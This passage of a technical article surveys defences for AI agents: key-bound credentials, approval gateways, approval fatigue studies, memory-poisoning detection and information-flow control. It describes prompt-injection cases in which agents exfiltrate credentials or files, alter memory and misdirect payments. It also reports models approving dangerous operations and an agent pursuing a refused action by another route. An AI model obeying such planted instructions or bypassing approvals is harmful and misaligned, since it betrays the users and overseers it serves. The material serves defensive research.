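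| AL3 | Hardware protects the key and also isolates and measures the agent's software |

A service could require at least AL2 for publishing. A developer's laptop would typically reach AL2, while AL3 needs confidential computing in the cloud. An infected laptop can still qualify for AL2, because the level describes how the key is stored, not whether the programs using it are trustworthy.

Ganesan hasn't built a full implementation, so there are no measurements of speed, usability or resistance to attack. Based on an informal security analysis, he predicts that the design would have blocked the Nx attack and Shai-Hulud because no usable tokens would have been on disk. That holds only if developers also get rid of the tokens they use themselves. If Alice kept a personal npm token in her home directory, the worm could take it even though her agent no longer needed one.

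### Which program is asking for a signature?

An unprivileged attacker can't copy a key from the hardware, but may be able to get the daemon to use it. The daemon therefore has to identify which program is making the request. As with Commey's broker, the user account alone isn't enough to do this, but on Linux the daemon can also get from the kernel the ID of the process at the other end of a local socket.

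Ganesan has the daemon sign only for processes it launched. The daemon identifies these by their lineage (the chain of processes that started them) and, where possible, by the developer's signature on the program. It would therefore refuse to sign for a malicious install script that Alice runs in her own terminal. It is less clear whether it would refuse if the agent ran the same script, because the script would then descend from a process the daemon had launched.

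The daemon could accept only the runtime itself, but that conflicts with Ganesan's proposal for Git, in which Git calls a helper program when it needs to log in. The agent starts Git as an ordinary command, so the daemon has to accept at least some of the programs the agent starts and distinguish Git from a hostile script that calls the same helper. Code signatures don't fully solve this, because a signature on the Python interpreter doesn't identify the script it is running, and a genuine copy of Git can still receive hostile instructions.

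Malware outside the agent could also start the agent and give it a prompt, much as the Nx malware did with its victims' AI tools. If the daemon launched the agent in response, the lineage would be correct, so the daemon's lineage check would not stop the attack, although the agent might refuse the prompt.

The lineage check can therefore keep out some programs, but it can't establish who chose the action. The mandate is the main limit on code that passes the check. Ganesan concedes that the check is weaker on systems that can't establish lineage reliably, and relies on human approval for high-risk actions. Running each agent in a small virtual machine would make the agent easier to separate from Alice's other programs, but not from the code it runs.

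### The laptop without and with root

Suppose npm supports Ganesan's design, and Alice adopts it and deletes every copy of her npm token. Her mandate lets the agent upload test versions of her library for a week, but full releases need her approval on her phone.

An unprivileged attacker gets a malicious script onto Alice's laptop. The script finds no publishing token in her files and can't read the daemon's memory, so it starts the agent and gets it to upload a test version containing malware. The daemon finds the right lineage and a mandate that allows the upload, so the hardware signs and npm accepts. The attacker can therefore use the credential on the laptop, but if the script copies the resulting access token to another machine, npm rejects it because that machine can't sign with Alice's key.

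An attacker who gains root can replace the daemon with a version that skips its checks, or use the daemon's access to the hardware directly. They can then use every agent key on the laptop without going through the agent. npm also checks the mandate, so it still refuses a full release without Alice's approval. The attacker could work from another machine by sending npm's challenges to the laptop for signing, but only while their code is still running on the laptop.

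Other ways of storing the credential give different results:

| Arrangement | Unprivileged attacker | Attacker with root |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived token in Alice's files | Copies it | Copies it |
| Short-lived, narrow token in Alice's files | Copies it, but the copy soon expires | Same |
| Bearer token held by a proxy under another account | Can't copy it, but can send requests the proxy allows | Copies it |
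| Token bound to a key, both in Alice's files | Copies both | Copies both |
| Token bound to a non-exportable key | Can't copy the key, but may get it to sign | Can't copy the key, but can make it sign |

An attacker can keep root access for months if nobody notices, so "while present" may be a long time. Once Alice discovers the intrusion and erases the laptop, the attacker can't obtain new signatures, and any token they copied soon expires. With the proxy, the attacker could keep using the stolen bearer token until Alice revoked it. In both cases, any malicious test version they uploaded would stay on npm until someone removed it.

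## Human approval that the agent cannot forge

Alice's mandate requires her to approve a full release on her phone before the agent can publish it. Several of the earlier designs, including Commey's, depend on a step like this. The protection this gives her depends on who can produce the approval and what it covers. Kodathala and colleagues found that approvals worked much better when they applied to one exact action and showed that action truthfully. Moving the approval from a trusted dialog on the agent's machine to a phone made no measurable difference in their tests. The phone can still matter, because an attacker who takes over the machine can take over the dialog too.

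The standard comes from ordinary logins. A password and a one-time code count as two factors only if stealing one doesn't also give the attacker the other. If Alice types both into the same fake website, the code adds no protection. European payment rules also require the code to match the payee and amount that the payer sees, so a thief can't use it for a different payment. For agents, these requirements become the two conditions mentioned earlier, that a hijacked agent can't produce the approval and that the approval is tied to the exact action that executes.

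### Seven properties of an approval

Kodathala and colleagues divide this standard into seven properties.

| Property | What it requires | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent independence | Nothing the agent controls can read, forge, answer, cover up or replay the approval | The agent approves its own action |
| Effect binding | The approval commits to the exact action that executes | Approval for one action lets another run |
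| Single use | The approval expires and causes at most one execution | One approved payment goes out twice |
| Trusted rendering | Trusted code draws the display from the action itself, apart from a labelled box for the agent's explanation, and different actions look different | The person approves something other than what the display shows |
| Non-repudiation | A third party can verify that the person's device signed this action | Nobody can later prove what the device approved |
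| Scope integrity | A standing permission covers only actions that match what the person approved, within stated limits | Permission to write to one recipient extends to another |
| Flood resistance | The agent can't get approval by sending many requests | The person eventually approves one of them |

In the simplest design, the agent asks Alice for approval in its own chat and waits for her to reply "yes". This approval isn't independent, because the agent writes the question and anyone who can post in the chat can answer it. Kodathala and colleagues cite a red-team exercise in which an agent asked for confirmation twice before a destructive reset. Both answers came from the person who had requested the reset, who wasn't the agent's owner.

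The model may also fail to request approval. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) told three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous operation, then had them judge 150 cases five times each. The models allowed 78% of the dangerous operations. One model treated the words "please execute this" as approval.

Trusted code on the same machine can show the approval request in a dialog whose text the agent can't change and whose button it can't click. This design produces no signature, so it doesn't provide non-repudiation, and it is independent of the agent only while the attacker can't reach the code behind the dialog.

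An approval signed on Alice's phone can have all seven properties, but the phone alone doesn't provide them. If the agent writes the text the phone displays, the approval lacks trusted rendering. If Alice approves a whole session instead of one action, the approval lacks effect binding.

### Binding an approval to one action

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that runs on its own machine, holds the credentials and controls every consequential action. Suppose Alice's agent asks it to publish version 2.1 of her library:

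1. The gateway converts the request into a canonical description, a standard form with only one way to write each action. The description includes the tool, every argument with its type, everything the action would affect and an expiry time. It leaves out the agent's explanation.
2. The gateway computes a digest of the description, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes.
3. The gateway stores the request and shows Alice a card on her phone, drawn from the description. The agent receives only a reference number.
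4. If Alice approves, her phone signs a challenge with a passkey. The challenge combines the digest with the reference number and a random value.
5. The agent sends the reference number back. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the description it stored. If the agent sends different arguments this time, nothing runs.

In symbols, and leaving out a fixed label, the phone signs c = H(h, id, n, g), where H is SHA-256, h is the digest of the description, id is the reference number and n is the random value. The last term, g, is the digest of any standing permission Alice grants at the same time, so the agent can't widen that permission later.

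The digest protects only what the description includes. Jing's first implementation bound each approval to the stated intent but not to the file that would run, so the file could change after approval. Jing then added a digest of the file's exact bytes. Alice's card should likewise identify the finished package, since a version number does not identify the package's contents. Another early version of Jing's system blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. Making approvals single-use raised this to 100%.

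One approval can also cause two actions without any attacker. Suppose a service sends an approved email but the connection fails before it can confirm this. If the agent tries again, the recipient may get the email twice. AID-Guard, a system by Tong and colleagues, treats the approval as used while the outcome is unclear. It permits a replacement only with evidence that the first attempt had no effect and can't still go through. None of their 80 tests of replacements, races and crashes on two online services produced a duplicate. However, when AID-Guard required every action to match an exact approved list, the share of harmless tasks that agents completed fell by 35 to 44 percentage points.

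Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that their gateway's binding holds. The proof assumes that Alice decides from the trusted part of the card, that only she can register the first passkey, and that the page on her phone shows the same action it asks the phone to sign. When they removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. The last assumption is necessary because the phone doesn't display the challenge it signs, and Alice sees only what the page shows her.

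Many frameworks for building agents don't bind approvals this tightly. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten and could measure effect binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one resisted some kinds of tampering, and in four the executed action could differ from the approved one. As far as they could tell, no framework produced an approval record that a third party could verify. They didn't test Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

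### What binding and a truthful display prevent

The gateway's main tests were 27,108 scripted trials and a replay of 609 combinations of task and attack from the AgentDojo benchmark. Simulations with fixed rules stood in for human approvers. One compared the whole card with what the task required, another missed differences at assumed rates, and a third accepted whatever the agent wrote as true.

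The results were clearest for binding. Four of the scripted attacks began after the approver had said yes and targeted effect binding, single use or scope integrity. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole session, and none succeeded against the gateway.

Binding doesn't help if the approver agrees to the wrong action. In the AgentDojo replay, the agent described the user's task while requesting the attacker's action. The attack succeeded 54% of the time when the approval card showed the agent's description, even though the approver compared the card with the task. When the card was generated from the requested action, the attack succeeded 3% of the time, and all of those successes were actions that the gateway's policy allowed without asking for approval, such as fetching a web page.

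There was no such improvement with the simulated approver who believed the agent. The gateway's card still included the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted, and the attack succeeded 54% of the time, as before. Removing the box reduced the success rate to 5%.

Some real people may behave like that approver. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants do everyday and professional tasks with the help of a compromised agent. Only 8.6% noticed that something was wrong. This suggests that designers shouldn't rely on users to doubt an agent's account of its own actions, though the figure doesn't measure how often people would miss a forged request, because the participants weren't reviewing approval cards.

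Some agents send approval requests to a language model instead of a person, so Kodathala and colleagues also tested 15 models from nine vendors. Each model judged 23 attacks and 11 legitimate requests that looked slightly unusual. The models caught 30% of the attacks when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the trusted card. In one case, the agent's description left out one of an email's recipients, and all 15 models approved the request when they saw that description but refused it when they saw the card.

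With the trusted card, the models also refused 16% of the harmless near misses, compared with none when they saw only the description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test. Many requests contained a placeholder instead of real text, and the models objected to sending it. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

Existing designs failed most often on trusted rendering. Kodathala and colleagues tested the approval form in MCP and found that payments of 10 and 10,000 to different accounts produced identical requests, so even a careful person couldn't have told them apart.

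### A phone or a dialog on the same machine

Kodathala and colleagues measured what the phone contributed by replacing it with a dialog on the agent's own machine. The dialog showed the same card but used no signature. The results were the same in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and simulated approver, and in every AgentDojo test.

The three exceptions came from an option, available only in the phone version, that let the approver allow similar requests in future. The option reduced one attack's success rate from 20% to 0% with the approver who sometimes overlooked details. With a careless approver, it raised the same attack's success rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later requests.

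The tests couldn't have shown the phone's main advantage, because the attacker never controlled the machine's display. They also couldn't show whether people read a card more carefully on a phone. But they suggest that a designer can get binding and a truthful display without a second device, as long as the attacker can't reach the dialog.

The approval is hard to keep out of the agent's reach if the dialog is an ordinary window drawn by a program running under Alice's account. On Linux desktops that use the older X11 display system, programs that Alice runs can generally read each other's input and see each other's windows. Microsoft's *User Account Control* warns that malicious software can imitate the Windows prompts for administrator rights.

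Windows therefore shows these prompts on a separate "secure desktop" by default. According to Microsoft, only trusted processes with system privileges can run there, which excludes anything running with the user's privileges. A broker that asked Alice for approval in a similarly protected place would be independent of the unprivileged attacker if it also ran outside her account.

In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built an on-host dialog for an agent that operates a web browser. The dialog reads details such as the recipient and amount from the form the browser is about to submit. It displays them in the browser's own interface, which web pages can't alter, and checks them again just before submission. In tests with simulated approvers, 68% to 100% of attacks succeeded without the dialog, depending on the model. None succeeded with it, and the agents completed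 78% of the legitimate tasks.

The attackers in those tests could plant content in web pages but couldn't change the browser or compromise the operating system. Code running as Alice is a stronger threat because it may be able to change the program that draws the dialog. The results therefore support using this design against planted text, but they don't show that it would stop an attacker who can run code as Alice, even without root privilege.

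An attacker with root can defeat any dialog on the laptop, including one on a protected desktop. They can display a false action, answer the dialog themselves or remove the check. The phone moves Alice's decision away from the laptop, but this helps only if something outside the laptop, such as npm, verifies her signature. The phone must also get its card from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, or it could show Alice one release and sign another.

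| How Alice approves | Hijacked agent that can't run its own code | Unprivileged attacker | Attacker with root on the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in the agent's chat | May answer for her | May answer for her | May answer for her |
| Dialog from a program under her account | Can't answer it | May imitate or alter it | Can bypass it |
| Dialog from a service outside her account, on a protected desktop | Can't answer it | Can't answer it | Can bypass it |
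| Signature on her phone, verified by a broker on the laptop | Can't produce it | Can't produce it | Can bypass the broker |
| Signature on her phone, verified by npm or a separate gateway | Can't produce it | Can't produce it | Can't produce it |

The table assumes that the phone and the kernel are secure until the attacker gains root, and that there is no other route to npm. If so, a well-protected dialog is enough against an unprivileged attacker. Kodathala and colleagues think the phone is worth the extra trouble when an attacker might compromise the agent's machine, or when someone may need to verify the approval later. A full release of Alice's library meets both conditions, because it affects everyone who updates and npm might need to investigate it.

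### Approval fatigue

An attacker who can't forge an approval may still get one easily by asking repeatedly. In the gateway tests, a flood of requests always succeeded against the simulated approver who sometimes overlooked details. The researchers then allowed only one pending request per session, limited how often the agent could ask, and locked it out after three refusals. The flood still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials. The phone and the on-host dialog performed equally because both gave the attacker the same number of chances. The exact figures depend on how often the approver overlooks a problem, which the researchers had to assume.

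Data on real users also suggest that frequent requests make approval a weaker safeguard. Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of the actions in those prompts are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness.

The experiment that compared Anthropic's classifier with paid testers is more informative, because each tester saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the results to support its decision to replace most prompts with a classifier. Still, one would expect fatigue to cause this kind of decline within sessions.

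A similar pattern appears when people review code that agents have written. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people on GitHub. Between each person's earlier and later reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined during the period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which suggests that they were checking less, though the agents may also have improved, which would justify more approvals.

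Many users stop reviewing requests altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often approvals work.

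*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that users may repeatedly approve requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust in the agent. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

### Fewer questions or better ones

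One response to fatigue is to let users set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading the user's private messages. Those who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the task.

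Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. When asked, they approved 66.8% of the requests that went beyond the task. It isn't clear why this rate was higher, because Yan assigned some of this group non-randomly and the figure covers only requests that their "ask" rules sent back. Only the "never" rules reliably prevented overreach, and participants chose just 16 of those.

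Some of the seven actions were arguably helpful. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but far fewer approved a public post saying the user was travelling. The study therefore measures whether people keep an agent to its task more than whether they notice an attack.

Giving people more relevant information seems to help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that can look harmless without their history. In one example, a user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent puts individual invoices in the file. A prompt to approve sending the file shows a permitted action and an approved recipient, but not that the file breaks the user's instruction.

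Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions using one of four displays:

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact arguments, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

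Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further benefit of stating the combined effect is uncertain, because only 20 participants tested each display and the estimated range for the difference included zero. Half of the requests were unsafe, a far higher share than most users would see, so participants may have been unusually alert. The better displays took about twice as long to review as the short description. That would be hard to sustain over hundreds of requests a day but reasonable for an occasional package release.

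The best display, the statement of the combined effect, didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with it, the same number as with the full log.

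## Harm done within the agent's own permissions

Alice can review an occasional package release, but her agent also takes hundreds of smaller actions a day that nobody approves. It adds notes to its memory, sends requests to the servers it needs and perhaps pays small bills. An attacker who controls the agent can use the same permissions to do harm. The kernel does not block this, because the agent's account is allowed to take these actions.

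Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when someone else tricks it into misusing its own authority. Podala Narasimha worries about this with agents that manage a cluster through their own powerful account. An employee with few permissions could ask such an agent to make a change that the employee couldn't make directly. The proposed remedy is for the agent to present a token naming both the employee and itself, so that each tool allows only actions that both are permitted to take.

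Permission checks don't help if the attacker's instructions arrive through someone who has the permissions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt for Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine set-up work, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials file, which the employee was allowed to access, and send the credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts.

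### An agent's self-state

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) examines the misuse of "self-state", which is anything stored on the machine that the agent later reads to decide how to act. This includes its instructions (such as its persona and rules of behaviour), its memory (lasting notes and records of past sessions) and its configuration (settings and scheduled tasks). Such misuse is especially hard for an operating system to stop because the agent needs permission to change at least some of this state during normal work. An attacker can use that permission to plant an instruction that the agent reads again in later sessions, long after the web page or email that carried it has gone.

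Chen and colleagues assume that a prompt injection has succeeded and that the agent does what the attacker wants under its own account. They trust the kernel, as well as the monitoring, policy and backup programs, which run under a separate account that the agent can't write to. Both conditions for an adequate defence therefore hold, but the defence still has to decide which writes to allow.

### The overlap condition

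Suppose Alice tells her agent which version of her code to release, and it adds a line to its memory file, MEMORY.md: "Publish releases from the main branch". The next day, hidden text on a web page gets the agent to add another line: "Publish releases from the beta branch". Outsiders can contribute code to the beta branch. A policy that checks only the account (the agent's), the file (MEMORY.md), the type of operation (append) and the size of the change (38 bytes, including the line break) receives the same input both times.

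Chen and colleagues state this generally. For a piece of self-state R, let L(R) be the legitimate operations on it and A(R) the attacker's. Let π(x) be the information that a particular defence receives about an operation x. The overlap condition is

∃ a ∈ A(R), ∃ ℓ ∈ L(R) : π(a) = π(ℓ)

At least one malicious operation a gives that defence the same input as a legitimate operation ℓ. If the defence bases its decision d only on this input, then d(π(a)) = d(π(ℓ)), so it must either allow both operations or block both.

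Whether an attack meets the condition depends on what the defence receives. A defence that also read the text would receive different inputs for Alice's two lines, but it would still need some way to establish which branch she wanted, since neither line looks suspicious. Not every attack on self-state meets the condition. Deleting the whole memory file, for instance, may look unlike anything the agent normally does.

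### What the operating system could prevent, detect and restore

Chen and colleagues sorted attacks by target, size of change and method (modifying, adding or deleting a file, or making it unreadable). This gave 23 combinations, which they turned into 43 operations on a small version of OpenClaw. They also ran harmless tasks in coding, knowledge work, system operations and general assistance. They recorded the runs with five Linux sources: the file-notification systems inotify and fanotify, the audit service auditd, eBPF probes in the kernel, and system-call captures from Sysdig.

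In 35 of the 55 attack runs, planted text led the model to make the change. In the other 20, a direct operation under the agent's account was used in place of the model. The recordings of harmless runs had no gaps, and a separate check confirmed that the monitoring picked up all 16 tested combinations of operation and target, so poor visibility doesn't explain the results.

For prevention, the researchers tried six ways of changing MEMORY.md against five protections.

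| Protection | Ways of changing the file that still worked |
|---|---|
| Read-only file owned by the agent | Replace it, delete it, or restore write permission and overwrite it |
| Read-only file owned by root | Replace it or delete it |
| Immutable flag on the file | None |
| AppArmor (Linux rules for individual programs) | None |
| Landlock | None |

Root ownership failed for the same reason it doesn't protect a hook in a directory Alice owns. The last three protections blocked every route, but in a paired test they also rejected an update the operator had approved. Such a rule prevents an agent from learning anything through its memory file as well as from being corrupted through it.

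Detection involved a similar trade-off. The researchers tested each detector on the attacks and on 60 harmless runs excluded from its training.

| Detector | What it examines | Attacks caught, of those it could judge | False alarms in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Changes to files | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Events that match set rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
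| UNICORN | Links between processes and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Statistical model, all workloads | Size and timing of writes | 19 of 23 | 10 of 60 |
| Statistical model for each workload | Size and timing of writes | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| Logistic regression | Size, timing and related features | 15 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| Decision tree | Size, timing and related features | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |
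| Sum of small decision trees | Size, timing and related features | 13 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

In 32 of the harmless runs, the agent legitimately changed its self-state. AIDE raised an alarm in all 32 and in none of the others, so it was detecting change. STIDE also raised alarms in 26 of the 28 runs with no change. The models in the last five rows had fewer false alarms, but they work only on writes with a measurable size, so they could be applied to only 23 of the attacks. The decision tree caught 15 attacks, just over a quarter of all 55. The harmless runs came from only 20 scenarios, so these rates are rough. The tree's false-alarm rate, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0% to 13%.

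The researchers also compared 21 attacks with harmless runs of the same tasks. The recordings identified the changed file and the responsible process every time. When the agent had first read an input file, the researchers could trace the path from that file to the write in 12 of 13 attacks and all 13 matching harmless runs. Such a trace would help Alice investigate, but it doesn't distinguish the attack from ordinary work.

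Recovery from backups worked best. Backups under the agent's own account could repair ordinary corruption but didn't survive an attack that also destroyed backups. Backups under a separate account survived and restored the exact file after each of eight further attacks. Restoring a backup loses any legitimate changes made since it was taken. A typical harmless session changed one item of self-state, but the average ranged from 0.15 items in coding to 2.09 in system operations. Someone also has to work out which backup predates the attack, a problem the experiment avoided by choosing the recovery point in advance.

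Chen and colleagues suggest making each update to self-state a separate security decision, for example through a trusted broker or a dedicated update phase, but they haven't tested either. An update phase alone wouldn't stop a hijacked agent that waits for the phase to begin, so the broker would still need evidence of what Alice wanted.

Filters that judge the text of a memory also have drawbacks. In *MemPoison* (2026), the most extreme filter, which rejected every new memory, blocked all attacks, but accuracy fell to 2.2% on questions that depended on a legitimate update. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured four more realistic defences on ordinary conversations. Together they added 4.5% to the text the models had to process, with no detectable loss of accuracy. However, one defence, a model that screened memories as the agent retrieved them, withheld at least one memory from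 14.9% of questions. A reviewer found no justification in the content for 48 of 50 sampled removals. Bhowmik didn't test any attacks, so the study doesn't show how much protection these defences provide.

### Secrets sent to a permitted destination

Network rules have the same problem when an attacker uses a server that the agent needs. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can contact only sites on an approved list. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the security company PromptArmor found a way to get files out through Anthropic's own service, which was on the list.

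The attack began with a file in the user's folder that contained hidden instructions and the attacker's Anthropic API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account. The virtual machine worked as designed, and the network proxy allowed the upload because it was going to Anthropic's address.

Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token. The company now regards allowing a site as allowing every function the site offers, including any that store or publish data.

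The fix works because the attacker needed a different credential. But if Alice's agent is allowed to post comments on a public project tracker, it can publish a secret there with its own credential, and the proxy would have no wrong token to reject. Searching outgoing text for secrets helps mainly against careless leaks. The two attacks that got past Commey's design, Zero-Trust Agent Cells, re-encoded an access key or split it across two requests. The log doesn't help much afterwards either because, as Anthropic points out, it shows only a successful, authorised request.

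### Payments that are authorised but wrong

Alice might also let her agent pay invoices. Restricting it to the bank's payment function doesn't ensure that the money goes to the right person. *GreyZone* (2026) tests a banking assistant with an invoice containing a note meant to redirect the payment. In one run, the assistant chose a payee other than the vendor and then asked the user to confirm, leaving the user's answer as the only protection.

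Signatures don't solve the problem either. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed mandates, much like Alice's, for purchases. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) notes that these protect the execution of a payment but not the reasoning behind it. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a camera for about $50. A quoting tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee, and the agent's software turns this into a mandate to pay anyone up to $80. A malicious merchant then charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature is valid. The suggested fix is for trusted code to display the exact maximum, point out that any payee is allowed, and refuse a maximum above the user's limit.

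The overlap condition has a counterpart for payments, where the possible loss can be calculated. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that has to make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer has approved one alternative recipient for each payment but allows only one change in total. Suppose the correct plan changes the recipient of the 12-unit payment. A hijacked agent could instead carry out an approved plan that changes the recipient of a 4-unit payment. It would then send 12 units to the old recipient and 4 to an alternative one, so 16 units would go to the wrong people.

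If the payment service has no trustworthy evidence of which plan is current, it can't refuse. The same requests would be correct if the payer had chosen the other plan, and the service has to accept them in that case. For up to q changes, the largest unavoidable loss is

D = max ( Σ aᵢ over i in I + Σ bⱼ over j in J )

where aᵢ is the amount of an original payment and bⱼ that of a replacement. I and J are sets of at most q payments each, with none in common. Here q is 1, so the maximum is 12 + 4 = 16.

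The possible loss depends on whether the limit applies to the total value of replacement payments or to their number. A cap on total value must be at least 12 to allow the correct plan, but that cap would also let the attacker make all three 4-unit replacements on top of the outdated payment of 12, for a loss of 24. Limiting the number of replacements to one keeps the loss at 16. On more realistic sets of payments, Zheng and colleagues found that limiting the number of replacements reduced the worst loss by about 3% to 17%. Waiting for trusted confirmation of the plan would eliminate the loss, but payments due before the confirmation would be late.

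### What reduces the harm, and what it costs

Giving an agent only the tools its current task needs removes many opportunities for misuse. In Alhindi's tests on seL4, this cut the share of injections that succeeded from 48% to 7%. Without an attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 68% to 58%, though a difference that size could be chance. Alhindi took the list of tools from the benchmark's own solutions. Someone who had to guess which tools a task needs would probably grant more of them, and more attacks would then succeed.

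Designers can also separate the part that reads untrusted text from the parts that act. Meta's rule of thumb, the Rule of Two, is that an agent should do at most two of three things: read untrusted input, access private data, and change something or send data out. Alhindi built a team of five agents to handle a firm's invoices. Each agent obeyed the rule, but the team broke it because the agents passed text to one another. A note hidden in a supplier's email reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 of those the agent changed a supplier's bank account.

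Alhindi then replaced the agent that read email with an ordinary program that extracts only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 more runs, no account changed. The program is less flexible than the agent and can't, for example, summarise a customer's complaint. It also passes on any total, even a false one, which the approving agent may accept.

Protected backups can restore an agent's memory, but they can't undo a leak or a completed payment. Podala Narasimha recommends that agents submit other changes as proposals in a version-control system wherever possible, so that people can review and reverse them. This slows the agent down and requires a reviewer.

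Tracking where data came from deals with the overlap most directly. If the defence also received the origin of Alice's two memory lines, it could see that one came from her and the other from a web page. The general method, information-flow control, labels data and carries the labels over to whatever the agent derives from it. Under the confidentiality rule in *Flowsh* (2026), data may leave only if every recipient has permission to read it. A summary that combined Alice's private notes with a public page would keep the stricter label, so the agent couldn't post it publicly in any encoding. A similar rule for trust could refuse a payment if the recipient's details came from an email.

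Attackers can try to hide where a memory came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways: the agent rewrites a malicious page in its own words, a trusted tool repeats the page's content, or several planted sources appear to agree. Louck's system records the origin of each memory when the agent stores it, and treats anything derived from an untrusted source as equally untrusted. In tests with eight models, such attacks succeeded up to 68% of the time against other defences and never against this one.

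A memory from an untrusted source can't determine a payment or other consequential action until two independent trusted sources support it or the user approves that exact action. This restriction depends on correct labels, which Louck assumes the attacker can't forge. An unprivileged attacker could forge them if the labelling program ran under the agent's account.

Labels tend to spread until they block useful work, because anything that touches restricted data becomes restricted too. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found in simulations that a better arrangement of agents and tools reduces this problem but can't eliminate it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that some designs give the model that plans the agent's actions more freedom by keeping untrusted text away from it. Without this separation, someone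 has to decide when to relax a label, and an attacker will try to influence that decision. Existing systems also slow agents down substantially, according to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026).

### The part of the risk that root doesn't change

An attacker with root on Alice's laptop could delete the protected backups stored there, switch off the label tracking and give the agent tools that its task doesn't need. These remedies therefore lose much of their value once the attacker gains root, unless another machine enforces them.

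The attacker doesn't need root to add the line about the beta branch, post a secret where the agent may post, or pay the wrong supplier within the agent's limit. This risk comes from what Alice has authorised her agent to do, so even a flawless kernel would not reduce it. Alice can reduce it by giving the agent less authority, or by relying on a recipient who has better information than the laptop holds. For example, a bank that compares each payee with the supplier's registered account could refuse the false payment no matter who controls her laptop.

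## Whether an unprivileged attacker stays unprivileged

The bank could refuse a false payment even if the attacker had root on Alice's laptop, but few defences on the laptop would still work. Separate accounts, sandboxes and brokers work only as long as code running as Alice can't gain root. Attackers usually gain root by exploiting a bug known as a local privilege escalation flaw.

Linux has long had bugs that let an unprivileged user gain root. Designers could reasonably leave them out of a threat model because turning one into a working attack took rare skill. AI models gained much of that skill during 2026.

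### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

In October 2026, OpenAI set a system of AI agents to find local privilege escalation flaws in Linux, prove that each one worked and write a patch for it. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that in a single run, the agents found 948 flaws and wrote patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million in API fees. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $1,280 per flaw. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), the agents used GPT-6 Cyber, a security model that OpenAI hadn't yet released.

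Scout and analyst agents looked for possible flaws. The system then tried to reproduce each one in an isolated environment, assessed whether it could lead to root access, and generated patches. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives the numbers for each stage.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws examined | 2,308 |
| Flaws reproduced | 1,724 |
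| Working exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack) | 1,169 |
| Distinct privilege escalation flaws behind those exploits | 948 |

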